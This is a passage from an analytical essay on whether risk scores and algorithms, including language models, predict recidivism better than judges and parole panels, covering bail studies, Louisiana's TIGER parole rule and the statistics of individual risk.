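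The set-up also helped the participants in ways a courtroom does not. After every answer, they learned whether they were right. They saw only a few facts, nearly all of them useful. And about half the defendants had been rearrested, so people who expected a lot of reoffending were not far wrong. Lin and colleagues varied these conditions in new experiments with 645 participants. The table gives the share of correct answers for the Broward defendants, first for any rearrest, as in the original study, and then for rearrest for a violent crime.

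| | Any rearrest (48% of defendants) | Violent rearrest (11%) |
|---|---|---|
| People who got feedback | 64% | 83% |
| People who got none | 62% | 60% |
| COMPAS | 65% | 89% |
| Answering "no" every time | 52% | 89% |

The first column confirms Dressel and Farid's result. In the second, people without feedback did very badly because they expected far more violence than there was, even though the researchers had repeatedly told them the base rate. COMPAS beat them by 29 points, but it did no better than answering "no" every time. It beat them by raising fewer false alarms, which would matter a great deal to the harmless defendants but is not evidence that COMPAS could identify the violent ones.

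Ranking offenders by risk is a better test of that. For two other groups of offenders, Lin and colleagues had ten further facts about things like work, education and drug use. One group was 1,954 people on probation, 9% of whom went back to prison. Participants who saw the fuller descriptions and got no feedback placed 58% of those who went back in the riskier half of the group, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The LSI-R placed 74% of them there, and a logistic regression fitted by the researchers placed 80%. People had ranked offenders about as well as the formulas when given only the few basic facts, but the additional facts improved the regression and hardly helped people.

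This is fairly strong evidence that a formula beats untrained people when they must combine many facts and reoffending is uncommon. Parole panels usually work in those conditions, and they seldom learn how their past decisions turned out. Real case files are also messier than these descriptions, which contained only relevant and consistent information. But judges have training and may know things that aren't on any form.

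Judges may not use much of what they know. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe an experiment by Dhami and Ayton (2001) in which a simple rule using two factors best described how about three-quarters of the participants made bail decisions. A later study found the same pattern in the records of two British courts. If judges rely on two factors, the participants in Dressel and Farid's experiment may have resembled them more than one would expect.

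### Judging the judges by their own decisions

Researchers who want to evaluate real judges have to work from court records. One difficulty is that a judge's decision may reflect more than her prediction of danger. She may think a man is harmless but imprison him because his crime deserves punishment, and counting that as a failed prediction would blame her for a mistake she did not make. Economists call this the problem of omitted payoffs. It is serious in sentencing and milder in bail hearings, where the law often restricts what judges may consider.

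The other difficulty is selective labels, the missing outcomes for jailed defendants. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) points out that the data come from the decision system that researchers hope to improve. Researchers can fill the gap by assuming that jailed defendants would have behaved like released defendants with similar records, but this assumption tends to favour the machine. If a judge jails a man with a short record because he threatened a witness in the corridor, for example, the assumption treats him as low-risk and counts her decision as an error, although she was right about him.

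Jon Kleinberg and colleagues found a partial way around this in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018). They used records of 758,027 cases from New York City, according to *From Arraignment to Resolution*, to train a model that combined many decision trees. The city's courts assigned cases to judges more or less at random, so more lenient and stricter judges had similar caseloads on average, and differences in who went free came from the judges.

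Suppose, for example, that two judges each get 100 similar defendants. The lenient one releases 90 and the strict one releases 80. Researchers use the model to pick the ten riskiest of the 90 people the lenient judge released, and treat those ten as if they had stayed in jail. The other 80 were all released, so their behaviour is on record. If 8 of them miss a hearing or commit a crime, compared with 12 of the 80 the strict judge released, the model has chosen the ten extra people to jail better than the strict judge did.

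The method works only for people whom some judge was willing to release. Kleinberg and colleagues had to make assumptions about how defendants jailed by even the most lenient judges would have behaved. They ran simulations under several assumptions, including some in which these defendants would have behaved worse than their records suggested.

Simulations in "Human Decisions and Machine Predictions" suggested that using its model to decide which defendants to release before trial could cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% without more crime. A city could not achieve both reductions in full. The figures assume that courts would always follow the model and that released defendants would go on behaving as they had. "Crime" here mainly means failing to appear in court, so a 24.7% reduction would consist largely of fewer missed hearings, which is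 useful to the courts but does little to protect anyone from violence.

The study is more convincing on why the judges did badly. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that judges released defendants with a predicted risk of 75% at nearly the same rate as those with a predicted risk of 48%. Strict judges jailed more people than lenient judges did, but the additional people came from across the whole range of risk instead of being the next most dangerous. Judges also gave too much weight to the current charge, so they tended to release high-risk defendants charged with minor offences and to treat low-risk defendants charged with serious ones as dangerous. A second model, trained only to imitate the judges' decisions, did better than the judges because it applied their usual decision in each type of case more consistently than they did.

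Ashesh Rambachan (2024) reanalysed the same data with fewer assumptions about what judges were trying to achieve, because judges who agree on a man's risk may still apply different thresholds for jailing him. He still estimated that at least 20% of the judges made systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. He found that a statistical rule would do better in the cases where those mistakes occurred, but whether it would do better in all cases depended on how one weighed unnecessary jailing against misconduct. So even the data most favourable to machines do not clearly support replacing judges altogether.

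These studies compare New York's judges with models that researchers trained on the city's records but that no court was using. They provide no evidence about the point scales most courts use, and little about parole or sentencing, where the outcomes are different and judges have other legitimate aims.

### A score in use against the judges of one county

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial of the Public Safety Assessment, a tool that courts use, in Dane County, Wisconsin. A judge there has to choose between cash bail and releasing the defendant on a signature, with no money down. The judge saw the tool's recommendation in about half of 1,891 cases. In the other half, the judge decided without seeing it, so those decisions can be compared with what the tool recommended.

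In those 943 cases, judges imposed cash bail 25% of the time, and the tool would have recommended it 36% of the time. Comparing their error rates again meant dealing with selective labels. Where judge and tool agreed, they made the same errors. In 195 cases the tool recommended cash bail but the judge released the defendant on a signature, so the records show what the defendant then did. In 89 cases the judge imposed cash bail but the tool recommended a signature, and nobody knows how those defendants would have behaved without bail. Ben-Michael and colleagues therefore calculated the largest and smallest possible difference in error rates, using the other half of the trial to narrow the range.

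The tool did worse than the judges. Following it would have imposed cash bail on more people who would have caused no trouble, without statistically significantly reducing the number of wrongly lenient decisions. Its overall error rate was also significantly higher for new violent crime, which occurred in 5% of cases. The researchers then varied the weight given to a false positive (unnecessary cash bail) from a hundredth to a hundred times that of a false negative (a missed offender). The evidence did not favour the tool at any weight in that range. For violent crime, it favoured the judges once an unnecessary cash bail counted for about a third as much as a missed offender. At much lower weights, the data were inconclusive.

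These were interim results from one county, covering about 40% of the cases in the trial. The recommendation also reflected local policy as well as predicted risk. A local formula turned the tool's three risk scores into advice based partly on the county's resources and its tolerance for misconduct, so some of the harshness may have come from where officials set the thresholds. But a better threshold might not have helped much. The researchers searched for the best rule for when to follow the tool, and even that rule reduced errors by only 0.4 percentage points on their most cautious assumptions. The rule was to follow the tool only for a few people with nearly every warning sign.

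The New York and Wisconsin findings could both be correct, even though they seem to conflict. In New York, Kleinberg and colleagues used a flexible model trained on a huge number of local cases, while the Wisconsin judges were compared with a nine-factor checklist designed to work anywhere. *From Arraignment to Resolution* describes research on defendants in Florida and Kentucky in which formulas short enough to fit on a page outperformed COMPAS, but such models did not transfer well between jurisdictions and needed local retraining. Where a model was trained may therefore matter more than how sophisticated it is. A county that cites the New York results to justify buying an off-the-shelf checklist is relying on evidence about a different kind of tool.

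### Language models as forecasters

General-purpose language models, the software behind chatbots, are a newer candidate for the machine in the second premise. They need no special training on criminal records and can read a case file in ordinary prose. Ben-Michael and colleagues tested one, Llama 3, on the Wisconsin cases. They told it to act as a Dane County judge, gave it the facts that the tool used, and asked for a decision and a reason. Its decisions were harsher than the real judges', with more unnecessary cash bail and a higher overall error rate.

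Mallari, Adebayo and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Models, Humans, Predictive Models*, gave three language models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, the same 1,000 Broward descriptions that Dressel and Farid had used. On average the models came within two percentage points of COMPAS, but the best one nearly matched it only when the description mentioned the defendant's race. None beat the human participants, but the models were compared with the majority vote of twenty people, which is usually better than one person's guess. All three models predicted reoffending more often than it occurred. When the researchers added COMPAS scores or the human answers to the descriptions, some models did better than the humans.

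More worryingly, Mallari and colleagues also found that adding a photograph made the models more accurate, even though the faces came from a research database and were not those of the defendants. They suspect that any image shifts the models into a different pattern of answers. A parole board could hardly defend a forecast that changed because of a stranger's photograph.

*AgenticSimLaw* (Chun, Elkins and Lee, 2026) compared language models with ordinary statistical models on survey data about 1,412 young Americans, 28% of whom were rearrested within three years. Predicting no rearrest for everyone would be right 72% of the time, and the best statistical model reached 76%. None of the four commercial language models got above 71%, and Claude 3.5 Haiku reached that figure by predicting no rearrests at all. Accuracy depended heavily on the prompt; GPT-4o-mini, for example, was right 48% of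 the time when asked for an immediate answer and 71% when asked to reason first. Having copies of a model play prosecutor, defence lawyer and judge in a simulated trial gave steadier results but was barely more accurate than the best simple prompt. The models' stated confidence was unrelated to whether they were right, so a panel could not treat it as a probability.

The models in these experiments date from 2024 and early 2025, and much stronger ones have appeared since. I don't expect the newer models to do much better with short descriptions, because better reasoning cannot supply facts that a description leaves out. On the Broward data, laypeople, COMPAS and a regression all scored between 62% and 68%.

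Long texts are the more likely source of better predictions. *Recidivism Prediction, Peer Effect Estimation, and Prediction-Powered Inference with LLM Text Measures* (2025) found that messages written in low-security correctional facilities helped to predict who would reoffend, where the recorded facts predicted little. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2026) found that a language model's forecasts added nothing to the recorded facts about one group of defendants, but the model had only those facts to read and no rich text. Neither study compared the software with a judge or a clinician.

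An agency might instead ask a language model to write the code for a conventional risk tool. The model would then have to correct for how past decisions distort the data. In child welfare, for example, families who received help may have had fewer problems afterwards because of it, so a careless analysis will classify families like them as safe to ignore. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (Zhang and Coston, 2026) tested whether models correct for this in child welfare, healthcare and employment. Without a hint, six models tested in August 2026 never did so in the child-welfare and healthcare tasks, while five newer models did so in 23% of their child-welfare answers and 2% of their healthcare answers. In more than half of their child-welfare answers, the newer models mentioned the problem in the explanation but did not fix it in the code. They almost always wrote correct code when given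 a plain description of how decisions affected outcomes, but whoever wrote the request had to know about the problem already.

The second premise is still unproven for the prisoner whose score is 30%. The best evidence that machines outperform judges comes from bail hearings, where the forecast covers a short period and the usual failure is a missed court date. His panel has to estimate the chance of violence over three years, and it can question him, read eleven years of reports and ask to see him again. Lin and colleagues' experiments give some reason to expect that a good formula would rank him more accurately than the panel would. Someone would have to test his prison's formula against similar panels, on similar prisoners, to find out whether it does.

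## Whether a machine can tell that someone has reformed

Suppose the prisoner whose score is 30% has finished a welding course during his eleven years in prison and has gone four years without a disciplinary charge. He tells the panel he is no longer the man who held up the shop. Staff who have known him for years may have a view on whether that is true. A formula can take account of any change in him only if its inputs include something he has done since his conviction.

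### What counts as reform

Reform is a lasting change in a person's aims, habits or self-control, large enough that he would not do serious harm even if he had the chance and nobody was watching. Calling someone reformed is therefore a claim about how he would act in conditions that a prison doesn't provide. Prison staff can see only that he has stopped offending, which people also do for other reasons.

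Many people stop offending simply because they get older. Men in their fifties commit far less violent crime than men in their twenties, and this is true even of men who regret nothing. Ageing cannot be reversed, so a parole panel that cares only about public safety can rely on it as much as on a change of heart. Whether a man changed or merely aged matters more to someone who thinks reform deserves a reward, because working for years to control his temper seems to earn him something that slowing down does not.

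A prisoner may also lack the opportunity to offend. He cannot rob a shop from a cell, so eleven years in prison without a robbery are very weak evidence of whether he will rob one after his release, when he has the opportunity again.

Good behaviour under supervision is better evidence, but it is ambiguous. Prisoners who want parole and parolees who could be sent back to prison both have a strong reason to keep the rules. Their record shows that they can control themselves when they have an incentive, which some people can't, but not how they will behave once the incentive is gone.

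### Static and dynamic factors

A score built on static factors, the facts about a person that can no longer change, cannot show that someone has reformed. Such a scale might give two points for a first arrest before the age of 18, three for an earlier violent conviction and two for a revoked parole. A man who enters prison with seven points will still have at least seven eleven years later. A conviction for stabbing another prisoner may raise his total, but nothing he does can lower it. Some of these scales also count current age, so scores fall as people get older, whether or not they have reformed.

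Such a scale may still rank people fairly well on the day they arrive. The CSG Justice Center's *Risk Instruments Guide* (2020) describes it as typical of the second generation of tools, which replaced subjective judgement with a set list of risk factors. The third generation, which includes the LSI-R, added dynamic factors such as attitudes and substance use. The guide suggests that these tools "may be sensitive to change".

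Dynamic factors tell staff what to work on and allow the score to fall, but a prison that measures them only at admission will miss any later change. *Dynamic Risk Scales Decay Over Time*, published by Canada's public safety department, argues for reassessment, but notes that dynamic tools may take more time and expertise to score than static ones. In a study of 3,421 people under supervision in New Zealand, Caleb Lloyd and colleagues (2020) found that updated ratings predicted reoffending better than older ones.

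Even an up-to-date dynamic score is only indirect evidence of reform. Most tools learn by comparing different people. If men who finish drug treatment reoffend less than men who don't, a model will lower the score of anyone who finishes it. But the men who finish may have been more determined from the start, in which case putting a reluctant prisoner through treatment would lower his score without making him any safer. The RisCanvi replacements are designed so that progress can only lower a score. This prevents the absurd result of a prisoner being rated riskier for making progress, but it does not show that the progress reduced his risk.

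Rewards make this worse, because once prisoners know that a certificate counts towards release, those who have not changed have as much reason to get one as those who have. The certificate still shows some persistence, but it distinguishes the two groups less well than it did when the model's designers collected their data. A prisoner may also lack a certificate because his prison does not run the course.

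### Louisiana's TIGER score

Louisiana has gone further than any other American state in letting a mostly static score decide who can ask for release. The state's corrections department and researchers at Louisiana State University developed the score, called TIGER (Targeted Interventions to Greater Enhance Re-entry), about a decade ago. They did so with a $1.75 million federal grant, under an initiative to help states reduce their prison populations. Keith Nordyke, a lawyer who helped to create TIGER, told ProPublica and the New Orleans newsroom Verite News that it was meant to steer counselling, therapy and job training to the people most likely to reoffend.

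TIGER also helped some prisoners get out. LSU's own account, *Justice Reinvestment* (2021), describes Andrew Hundley, who received a sentence of life without parole for murder at the age of 15. He won parole in 2016, after 19 years, partly because Nordyke could show the board his low TIGER score. Statewide use began in 2018. The previous tool had 13 questions, was right 62% of the time and rated most prisoners as medium risk. LSU puts TIGER's accuracy at 80% or more, based on what happened to over 100,000 people released in the state. That is the developers' own figure, and without the number of errors of each kind, we cannot tell how many of the people rated moderate or high risk would have stayed out of trouble.

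In 2024 Louisiana's new governor, Jeff Landry, persuaded the legislature to restrict parole, abolishing it for nearly everyone who committed a crime after August 1 of that year. For people already in prison, the Louisiana Legislature's *Résumé Digest, Act 11 (SB 5)* (2024) lists five conditions for parole. A prisoner must have gone 36 months without a major disciplinary offence, completed 100 hours of pre-release programmes if his prison offers them, had any drug treatment he needs, and either finished a course in literacy, basic education or job skills or obtained a school-leaving certificate. He must also be rated low-risk by an instrument approved by the head of the corrections department. The department uses TIGER.

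The first four conditions concern things a prisoner can do. But he has to meet all five, so no amount of progress makes up for a moderate score. Under the previous law, a low-risk rating was one of the conditions for winning parole by a majority vote, and prisoners without that rating could still win parole if the panel was unanimous. The Louisiana Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 5* (2024) requires both the rating and a unanimous vote.

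TIGER scores a prisoner mostly on his past, including his crimes, his work history, his age at first arrest, any marijuana convictions and any earlier revocation of parole. It does not count anything he has done in prison to rehabilitate himself. According to the corrections department, about 13,000 people, nearly half the state's prisoners, were rated moderate or high risk, although some could not have applied for parole anyway.

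Calvin Alexander was 70, nearly blind and in a wheelchair, and had served more than half of a 20-year sentence for drug offences. He had taken anger management classes, learned a trade, enrolled in drug treatment and kept a clean disciplinary record. Two months before his parole hearing in September 2024, prison officials wrote to him that he was a moderate risk and no longer eligible for parole. Decades earlier, while on parole for drug possession, he had drunk alcohol and broken curfew, and past parole violations weigh heavily in the risk score.

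His case also shows that the score predicts a return to prison within five years, which is how LSU measures recidivism. Someone can return for drugs or a broken curfew without hurting anyone. Nordyke said the developers looked at 15 years of releases and found that nobody convicted of second-degree murder had come back. A tool fitted to such data may well rate an old drug user as riskier than a murderer. That rating is useful for deciding who needs drug treatment, but it is a poor reason to keep the drug user in prison as a threat.

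Before the law changed, Alonzo Allen, who had the same rating and a similar record, was able to argue his case to the parole board. He was serving 40 years for drug offences and carrying a gun, and had twice had his parole revoked. At his hearing in 2021, the prison's warden said that Allen kept taking classes after he had earned all the time off his sentence that he could. Taking classes without that reward is better evidence of reform than a certificate that earns one, though Allen may still have hoped to impress the board. When a board member asked whether the score could be wrong, Allen said it was, and the board voted unanimously to release him. Nearly four years later he was sober, worked full time as a truck driver and had not violated his parole. Reporters chose his case, and a single case can't show how often the board got such decisions right. But under the present rule, no board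 would hear the warden's evidence about whether he had changed.

Parole in Louisiana then fell to its lowest level in 20 years. The board freed 185 people in Landry's first two years as governor, compared with 858 in the two years before, according to Verite News' *Louisiana paroles its lowest number of prisoners in 20 years* (2026). Hearings fell from 1,785 to 714. At the board's earlier grant rate of about 48%, those 714 hearings would still have freed around 340 people. The rest of the drop came from the board refusing parole more often. By then, Landry had appointed five of its seven members.

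Nobody has worked out how much of the fall in hearings is due to TIGER. The board recorded at least 70 hearings cancelled because of risk scores between August and mid-December 2024, and some prisoners probably never applied because they knew they would be turned down. The stricter disciplinary rule also excluded people. The board's director, Francis Abbott, told ProPublica that the number of hearings was falling anyway, because a 2017 law had produced a temporary surge in releases and the prisoners who remained were more often violent or sexual offenders.

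According to the same coverage, 22.2% of parolees returned to prison within five years, compared with 40.3% of people who served their full terms. These figures show that the old board did not simply release the most dangerous prisoners. But boards choose people they expect to do well and then supervise them, so we can't infer from the gap what would happen if Louisiana paroled the people TIGER now excludes.

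The rule was still in force in May 2026, when *Louisiana's Tough-on-Crime Policies Stand to Cost Taxpayers Millions More* (Webster, Maldonado and Alcantara, 2026) examined the governor's request for a larger prison budget. Nobody seems to have challenged the rule itself in court yet, although several legal scholars think it may be unconstitutional. The US Constitution forbids laws that increase the punishment for a crime after someone has committed it. Sonja Starr, a law professor at the University of Chicago, argues that the chance of parole has traditionally been part of a sentence, so a score that prisoners can't improve appears to lengthen sentences already imposed.

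A ruling by the federal appeals court that covers Louisiana gives this argument some support. Clarke's *Change in Texas Parole Law May Be Ex Post Facto Violation* reports the court's holding that Texas might have acted unconstitutionally when it required a man convicted in 1975 to win the votes of two-thirds of the whole parole board instead of a majority of a panel. Louisiana's bar looks more severe than a voting rule, since it ends a prisoner's chances of parole altogether, but a prisoner challenging it would probably still have to show that he had a real prospect of parole before. In Tennessee, two prisoners filed a proposed class action in 2023 over the parole board's use of another score, Strong-R. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Thomas v. Montgomery* lists the case as ongoing.

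### How risk falls with time

A score that never changes does more harm because people do change. Researchers who have followed offenders for decades find that the risk of a new offence falls steadily the longer someone goes without one.

Blumstein and Nakamura (2009) followed 88,000 people first arrested in New York State in 1980 for 25 years, according to a National Institute of Justice summary. They studied how long someone had to go without a new arrest before his risk of one was no higher than that of other people his age. For those first arrested at 18, it took 7.7 years after a robbery, 4.3 years after an aggravated assault and 3.8 years after a burglary. Their risk also fell towards that of people the same age who had never been arrested but did not quite reach it, so employers would have to decide how small a difference they could ignore. *Evaluating the Impact of "Old" Criminal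 Conviction Decision Guidelines* summarises this and similar studies as finding that risks become similar after an average of 7 to 10 years.

In later work, Blumstein and Nakamura found that Black people's risk of rearrest was about twice that of white people shortly after a first arrest, but that the two risks became similar after a long period without another arrest, according to the National Institute of Justice. A tool that used only the early difference would keep rating Black people as higher risk after the risks had become similar.

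The study followed people from arrest rather than release, so it was not limited to prisoners whom a board had chosen to free. But many first arrests don't lead to prison, and the study's results may not hold for someone with a long record. In state records, people who move away or die can also look as if they have stopped offending.

Sex offenders are a harder test, because many laws treat them as dangerous for life. *High-Risk Sex Offenders May Not Be High Risk Forever* (Hanson, Harris and colleagues, 2014) combined 21 samples, totalling 7,740 offenders followed for up to 20 years. Of those whom a static tool rated high risk, 22% committed another sexual offence within five years of release. Among those with the same rating who went ten years without another sexual offence, 4.2% committed one in the next five years, a fivefold difference that their static scores hardly reflected.

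Hanson et al. (2025), in *Registries Obscure Sexual Recidivism Risk*, found a similar decline among all 45,145 people on Michigan's sex offender registry, of whom 3 to 5% had reoffended sexually after five years and 10% after 20. Because the study covered the whole registry, the researchers could not have picked an unusual sample, though the figures still leave out offences that nobody reported. Hanson, in *Release from the sex offender label*, writes that most people reach the point of desistance after about ten years, and sooner if they settle well in the first few years.

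A group's average risk of reoffending can fall over time even if nobody in it changes, so the fall doesn't prove that individuals have reformed. Suppose that 100 people leave prison, 50 with a constant 30% chance of reoffending each year and 50 with a constant 3% chance. In the first year, the average risk is 16.5%. By the eleventh, the average among those who have not reoffended is 4%, because most of the high-risk people have reoffended and are no longer counted.

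Both processes are probably at work, together with ageing. For many decisions it doesn't matter how much each contributes. An employer looking at a man who has not offended for ten years can rely on the 4% either way. But the findings are much less useful to the prisoner before the panel, because nearly all these years were spent in the community, where people had chances to offend and did not take them. His eleven years inside don't count in the same way, and he can't produce the evidence that would count unless the state releases him.

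### Whether anyone can be beyond reform

A state can imprison someone for life without any review because it thinks the crime deserves that punishment, or because it thinks he will always be dangerous. The second reason requires a forecast for the rest of his life, which critics of such sentences argue nobody can make.

In *Graham v. Florida* (2010), the US Supreme Court barred life without parole for juveniles who had not killed anyone, partly because it doubted that a court could tell at sentencing which of them would never change. *Miller v. Alabama* (2012) held that a state could not impose the sentence automatically on juveniles who had killed. The court wrote that even expert psychologists struggle to distinguish passing immaturity from "irreparable corruption". *Montgomery v. Louisiana* (2016) applied *Miller* to people already in prison and allowed states to comply by giving them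 a chance of parole.

In *Jones v. Mississippi* (2021), the court held that a judge who has discretion to choose a lesser sentence may impose life without parole on a juvenile who killed, without finding that he is beyond reform. Although such corruption is hard to identify, the court kept the sentence and did not require judges to establish the fact that was supposed to justify it. The ruling is much harder to defend if the sentence rests on the danger the juvenile poses than if it rests on what his crime deserves.

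The European Court of Human Rights took a different approach in *Vinter and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2013), a case about adult murderers, holding that a life sentence is inhuman unless the prisoner has some prospect of release and a review that can consider whether he has changed. The court reasoned that punishment, deterrence, public protection and rehabilitation may all justify detention at the start, but the balance between them can shift over the years. It also held that a prisoner should know from the outset what he must do to be considered for release. It noted that the law and practice of other countries supported a first review within 25 years.

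The court ruled out deciding in advance that no future review could ever come out in a prisoner's favour. It did not free anybody or suggest that the applicants were safe. Douglas Vinter had served time for one murder, been released on licence, and then killed his wife, which shows that a review can also go badly wrong by releasing someone dangerous.

*Miller* and *Montgomery* also led to something like a test. Philadelphia had more than 300 people serving life without parole for crimes they committed as juveniles. In *Resentencing of Juvenile Lifers*, Tarika Daftary-Kapur and Tina Zottoli (2020) studied 174 who had been released by the end of 2019. After an average of 21 months, police had rearrested six and courts had convicted two, or about 1%. Because the group was so small, the true conviction rate could plausibly have been as high as 4%, which would still be low.

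Courts had to resentence these people and the parole board had to approve their release, so those who seemed most dangerous were more likely to stay in prison. Most were also middle-aged or older, and 21 months is a short time. We therefore can't tell whether their success was due to reform or ageing. Nor does it show that any judge forecast wrongly, because the original sentences were automatic. But it is strong evidence against the assumption behind those sentences, that everyone who kills at 16 must be kept in prison until he dies. Hundley's charity, the Louisiana Parole Project, reports a recidivism rate below 2%, but it uses TIGER scores to help choose its clients.

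A machine is no better able than a judge to determine that someone is beyond reform. To test a forecast that a person will be dangerous for life, researchers would have to release people with the same forecast and follow them until they died, but agencies keep those people locked up. Most of the studies behind existing tools also cover only a few years, and predictions seem to get worse over longer periods.

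A panel can arguably decide whether to release a man now without declaring that he will never change. It needs only the probability that he will be violent in the next few years. Doctors and insurers routinely act on probabilities without claiming to know what will happen to any one person. If a well-calibrated forecast puts the man's risk at 60%, the panel may reasonably keep him in prison, even though he might change one day.

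This seems right for a decision that someone will soon review, but it doesn't justify a permanent one, because small chances of change add up. Suppose a prisoner has only a 10% chance of becoming safe in any five-year period. At every review, the panel could truthfully say that he will probably still be dangerous five years later. But over 30 years, his chance of becoming safe at some point is 1 − 0.9⁶, or about 47%. A court that relied on the first forecast to impose a life sentence without review would have close to an even chance of holding a harmless man 30 years later.

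### Forecasts that make themselves true

A score can also reduce the chance that someone reforms. Suppose a prisoner has a 20% risk of reoffending if he gets treatment and a 30% risk if he doesn't. A tool puts his risk at 30%, so the prison gives his place on the treatment course to someone with a better score. If the prison does this to 1,000 similar men, about 300 will reoffend, roughly 100 more than if they had been treated. The tool will still pass the usual checks because it is calibrated, meaning that its 30% forecast matches the share of men who reoffended.

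The best evidence that this happens comes from an experiment in California. In *Unintended Consequences*, Gerald Gaes and Scott Camp (2009) studied 561 men classified for Level III, a fairly high security level. The state had randomly assigned them to either a Level III prison or a Level I prison, the lowest level. The men sent to Level III returned to prison at a rate 31% higher than those sent to Level I. Because the assignment was random, differences between the men are unlikely to explain this result. The study covers one state and one group of prisoners, but it suggests that systems such as the one Michigan is about to try may partly produce the risks they measure.

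Officials in Louisiana worried about a similar effect when they introduced TIGER. Rhett Covington, an assistant secretary of the corrections department, told LSU that too much supervision makes low-risk people riskier, because it takes them away from their jobs and social lives. The 2024 law may have created another. Alexander, who cannot read or write, answered the reporters' questions by dictating to a fellow prisoner. He said that people who had lost hope of shortening their sentences "have turned to drugs and violence". If so, some will get disciplinary records that seem to confirm their scores. But this is one prisoner's account of others, and no one has published figures that would test it.

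*The Imperishable Record, Forgiveness, & the Future of Criminal Justice* (Fenwick, Jurcys and Porsdam-Mann, 2026) proposes that risk classifications should expire. It draws on Hegel's criticism of the judge who treats a deed as the whole truth about the person who did it, and on Hannah Arendt's worry that without forgiveness nobody could ever escape the consequences of a single act. A risk score can cause both problems when officials read "high risk" as a description of a man's character and then use it in one decision after another.

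One proposed remedy is a "right to remain unfinished", made up of four rights. Old records would carry less weight as time passed. A person could ask for a new assessment even if the old one was correct at the time, and would be entitled to a proper reconsideration but not necessarily a better result. Agencies would have to redo risk classifications periodically and take later conduct into account. The law would also stop agencies from using some records in some decisions, while letting them keep those records for other purposes, such as research.

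Fenwick and colleagues accept that software has an advantage over people here. A programmer can make a classification lapse on a fixed date, while no one can make a judge stop thinking about a conviction she remembers. This is a good answer to the view that only humans can give someone a second chance. However, it shows only that machines can be built to reopen a person's case, which doesn't mean they can tell whether the person has reformed.

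Expiry would achieve little if scores were recalculated from the same static facts. Louisiana could recalculate Alexander's score every year and would still rate him a moderate risk. The proposal needs the other rights too, especially the right to have old records count for less over time, and someone would have to estimate how fast each kind of record should lose weight. The studies of falling risk could help with this for people living in the community. For prisoners, an agency would have to measure which changes during custody are followed by less offending after release, and it could do that only by releasing some people its present score would exclude.

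The effect of an expiry rule also depends on what happens when a classification lapses and nobody renews it. If an employer or a probation office may no longer treat someone as high-risk, the delay in reassessing him helps him. But under Louisiana's law, a prisoner needs a current low-risk rating to get parole, so one with no rating would be no better off than Alexander. An expiry rule would protect him only if the law also required the parole board to hear his case when the state had failed to reassess him in time.

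## Judging one person by the record of others

Suppose the panel refuses to release the prisoner whose score is 30%, and he replies, "You are punishing me for what people like me did." The score does summarise how other men with similar records behaved after release, but his complaint could mean any of three things, each of which could be true without the others. Other men's behaviour may be poor evidence about him. It may be good evidence but the wrong kind of reason to lock someone up. Or the mistakes such evidence produces may fall mostly on certain groups.

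### What a group's record shows about one member

*Precision of actuarial risk assessment instruments* (2007), by Hart, Michie and Cooke, makes the best-known argument that risk scores reveal almost nothing about an individual. They used published results for the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide (VRAG), a tool that sorts violent offenders into nine categories. Of the 116 people in the middle category, 41 (35%) committed further violence. Another 116 people would probably have given a slightly different figure. The 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in 95% of samples, was 27% to 44%. Hart, Michie and Cooke then calculated a range of 3% to 91% for the risk of a single person in the category, and concluded that the test results were "virtually meaningless" for individuals.

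For the second range, they used a standard formula that needs only the observed rate and the number of people observed, and gives a wider range when there are fewer people. They kept the rate at 35% but changed the number of people from 116 to 1. Mossman and Sellke (2007), in *Avoiding errors about ‘margins of error’*, objected that this makes no sense when the rate comes from 116 people. One person either reoffends or doesn't, so a sample of one can only show a rate of 0% or 100%, not 35%.

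Imrey and Dawid (2015), in *A Commentary on Statistical Assessment of Violence Recidivism Risk*, went further and argued that no correct version of the calculation exists for data of this kind. They distinguish two meanings of "his risk". An individualised risk is the rate of offending among people who share a man's recorded characteristics, and every scoring tool produces this kind of number. An individual risk would be his own tendency to offend, which may differ from that of others with the same score.

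They ask us to imagine two populations in which 60% of people reoffend. In one, everyone has a 60% risk of reoffending, and who does so is down to chance. In the other, 60% are certain to reoffend and the rest never would. Despite these different individual risks, researchers who followed people from either population would see the same results. If they picked two people at random from either one, there would be a 36% chance that both would reoffend, a 48% chance that exactly one would, and a 16% chance that neither would.

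Researchers could tell the two populations apart only by observing the same people many times, as doctors do with migraines or epileptic seizures. But they cannot release a man repeatedly over the same three years to see how often he hurts someone. With one outcome per person, the data do not show how individual risks vary within a category, so nobody can calculate a margin of error for one person's risk.

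In *Authors' reply*, Hart, Michie and Cooke (2007) admitted that their method was makeshift and partly blamed the tools' developers for using unsuitable statistics. They still held that if their margins of error were wrong, the real ones were unknown or incalculable, which was just as unacceptable for anyone who wanted to use the tests responsibly. But a psychiatrist who has interviewed a man for ten hours cannot state a margin of error for his individual risk either, and Imrey and Dawid point out that demanding one would rule out every method of assessing risk. The panel still has to decide, and Mossman and Sellke argue that if it knows only a man's category, differences within the category that nobody can identify give it no reason to treat him differently from the other members.

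The statisticians have the stronger argument in this dispute, but it does not make every tool's figures precise. Imrey and Dawid agree that the estimates were unreliable in a later study by Hart and Cooke, which built a scale from only 90 sex offenders, 16 of whom reoffended. A larger sample would remedy that problem.

The prisoner is right to object to a common way of talking about risk. When a panel tells him "your risk is 30%", it knows only that, if the tool is well calibrated, about 30% of men with records like his were violent within three years. The wording sounds as if the panel is describing something inside him, as a doctor might report his blood pressure.

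It also needs a definition of "records like his". He is an armed robber, he has served eleven years, and he has four clean years behind him. Each of these facts places him in a different group, and each group may have a different rate of violence. Statisticians call this the reference class problem. *Reconciling Heterogeneous Effects in Causal Inference* (2024) quotes Philip Dawid's warning that the calculated risk "will depend on the choice of background variables". The 78 Catalan formulas that disagreed about some 30% of people show how this can happen in practice.

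Narrower groups resemble the prisoner more closely but contain fewer people. VRAG's highest category had only nine members, all of whom were violent again, and the confidence interval ran from 70% to 100%. Imrey and Dawid narrowed it to between 76% and 89% by assuming that risk rises in a regular way from one category to the next. Under that assumption, the estimate for the highest category depends partly on how people in the lower categories behaved.

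### Ninety-nine attackers out of a hundred

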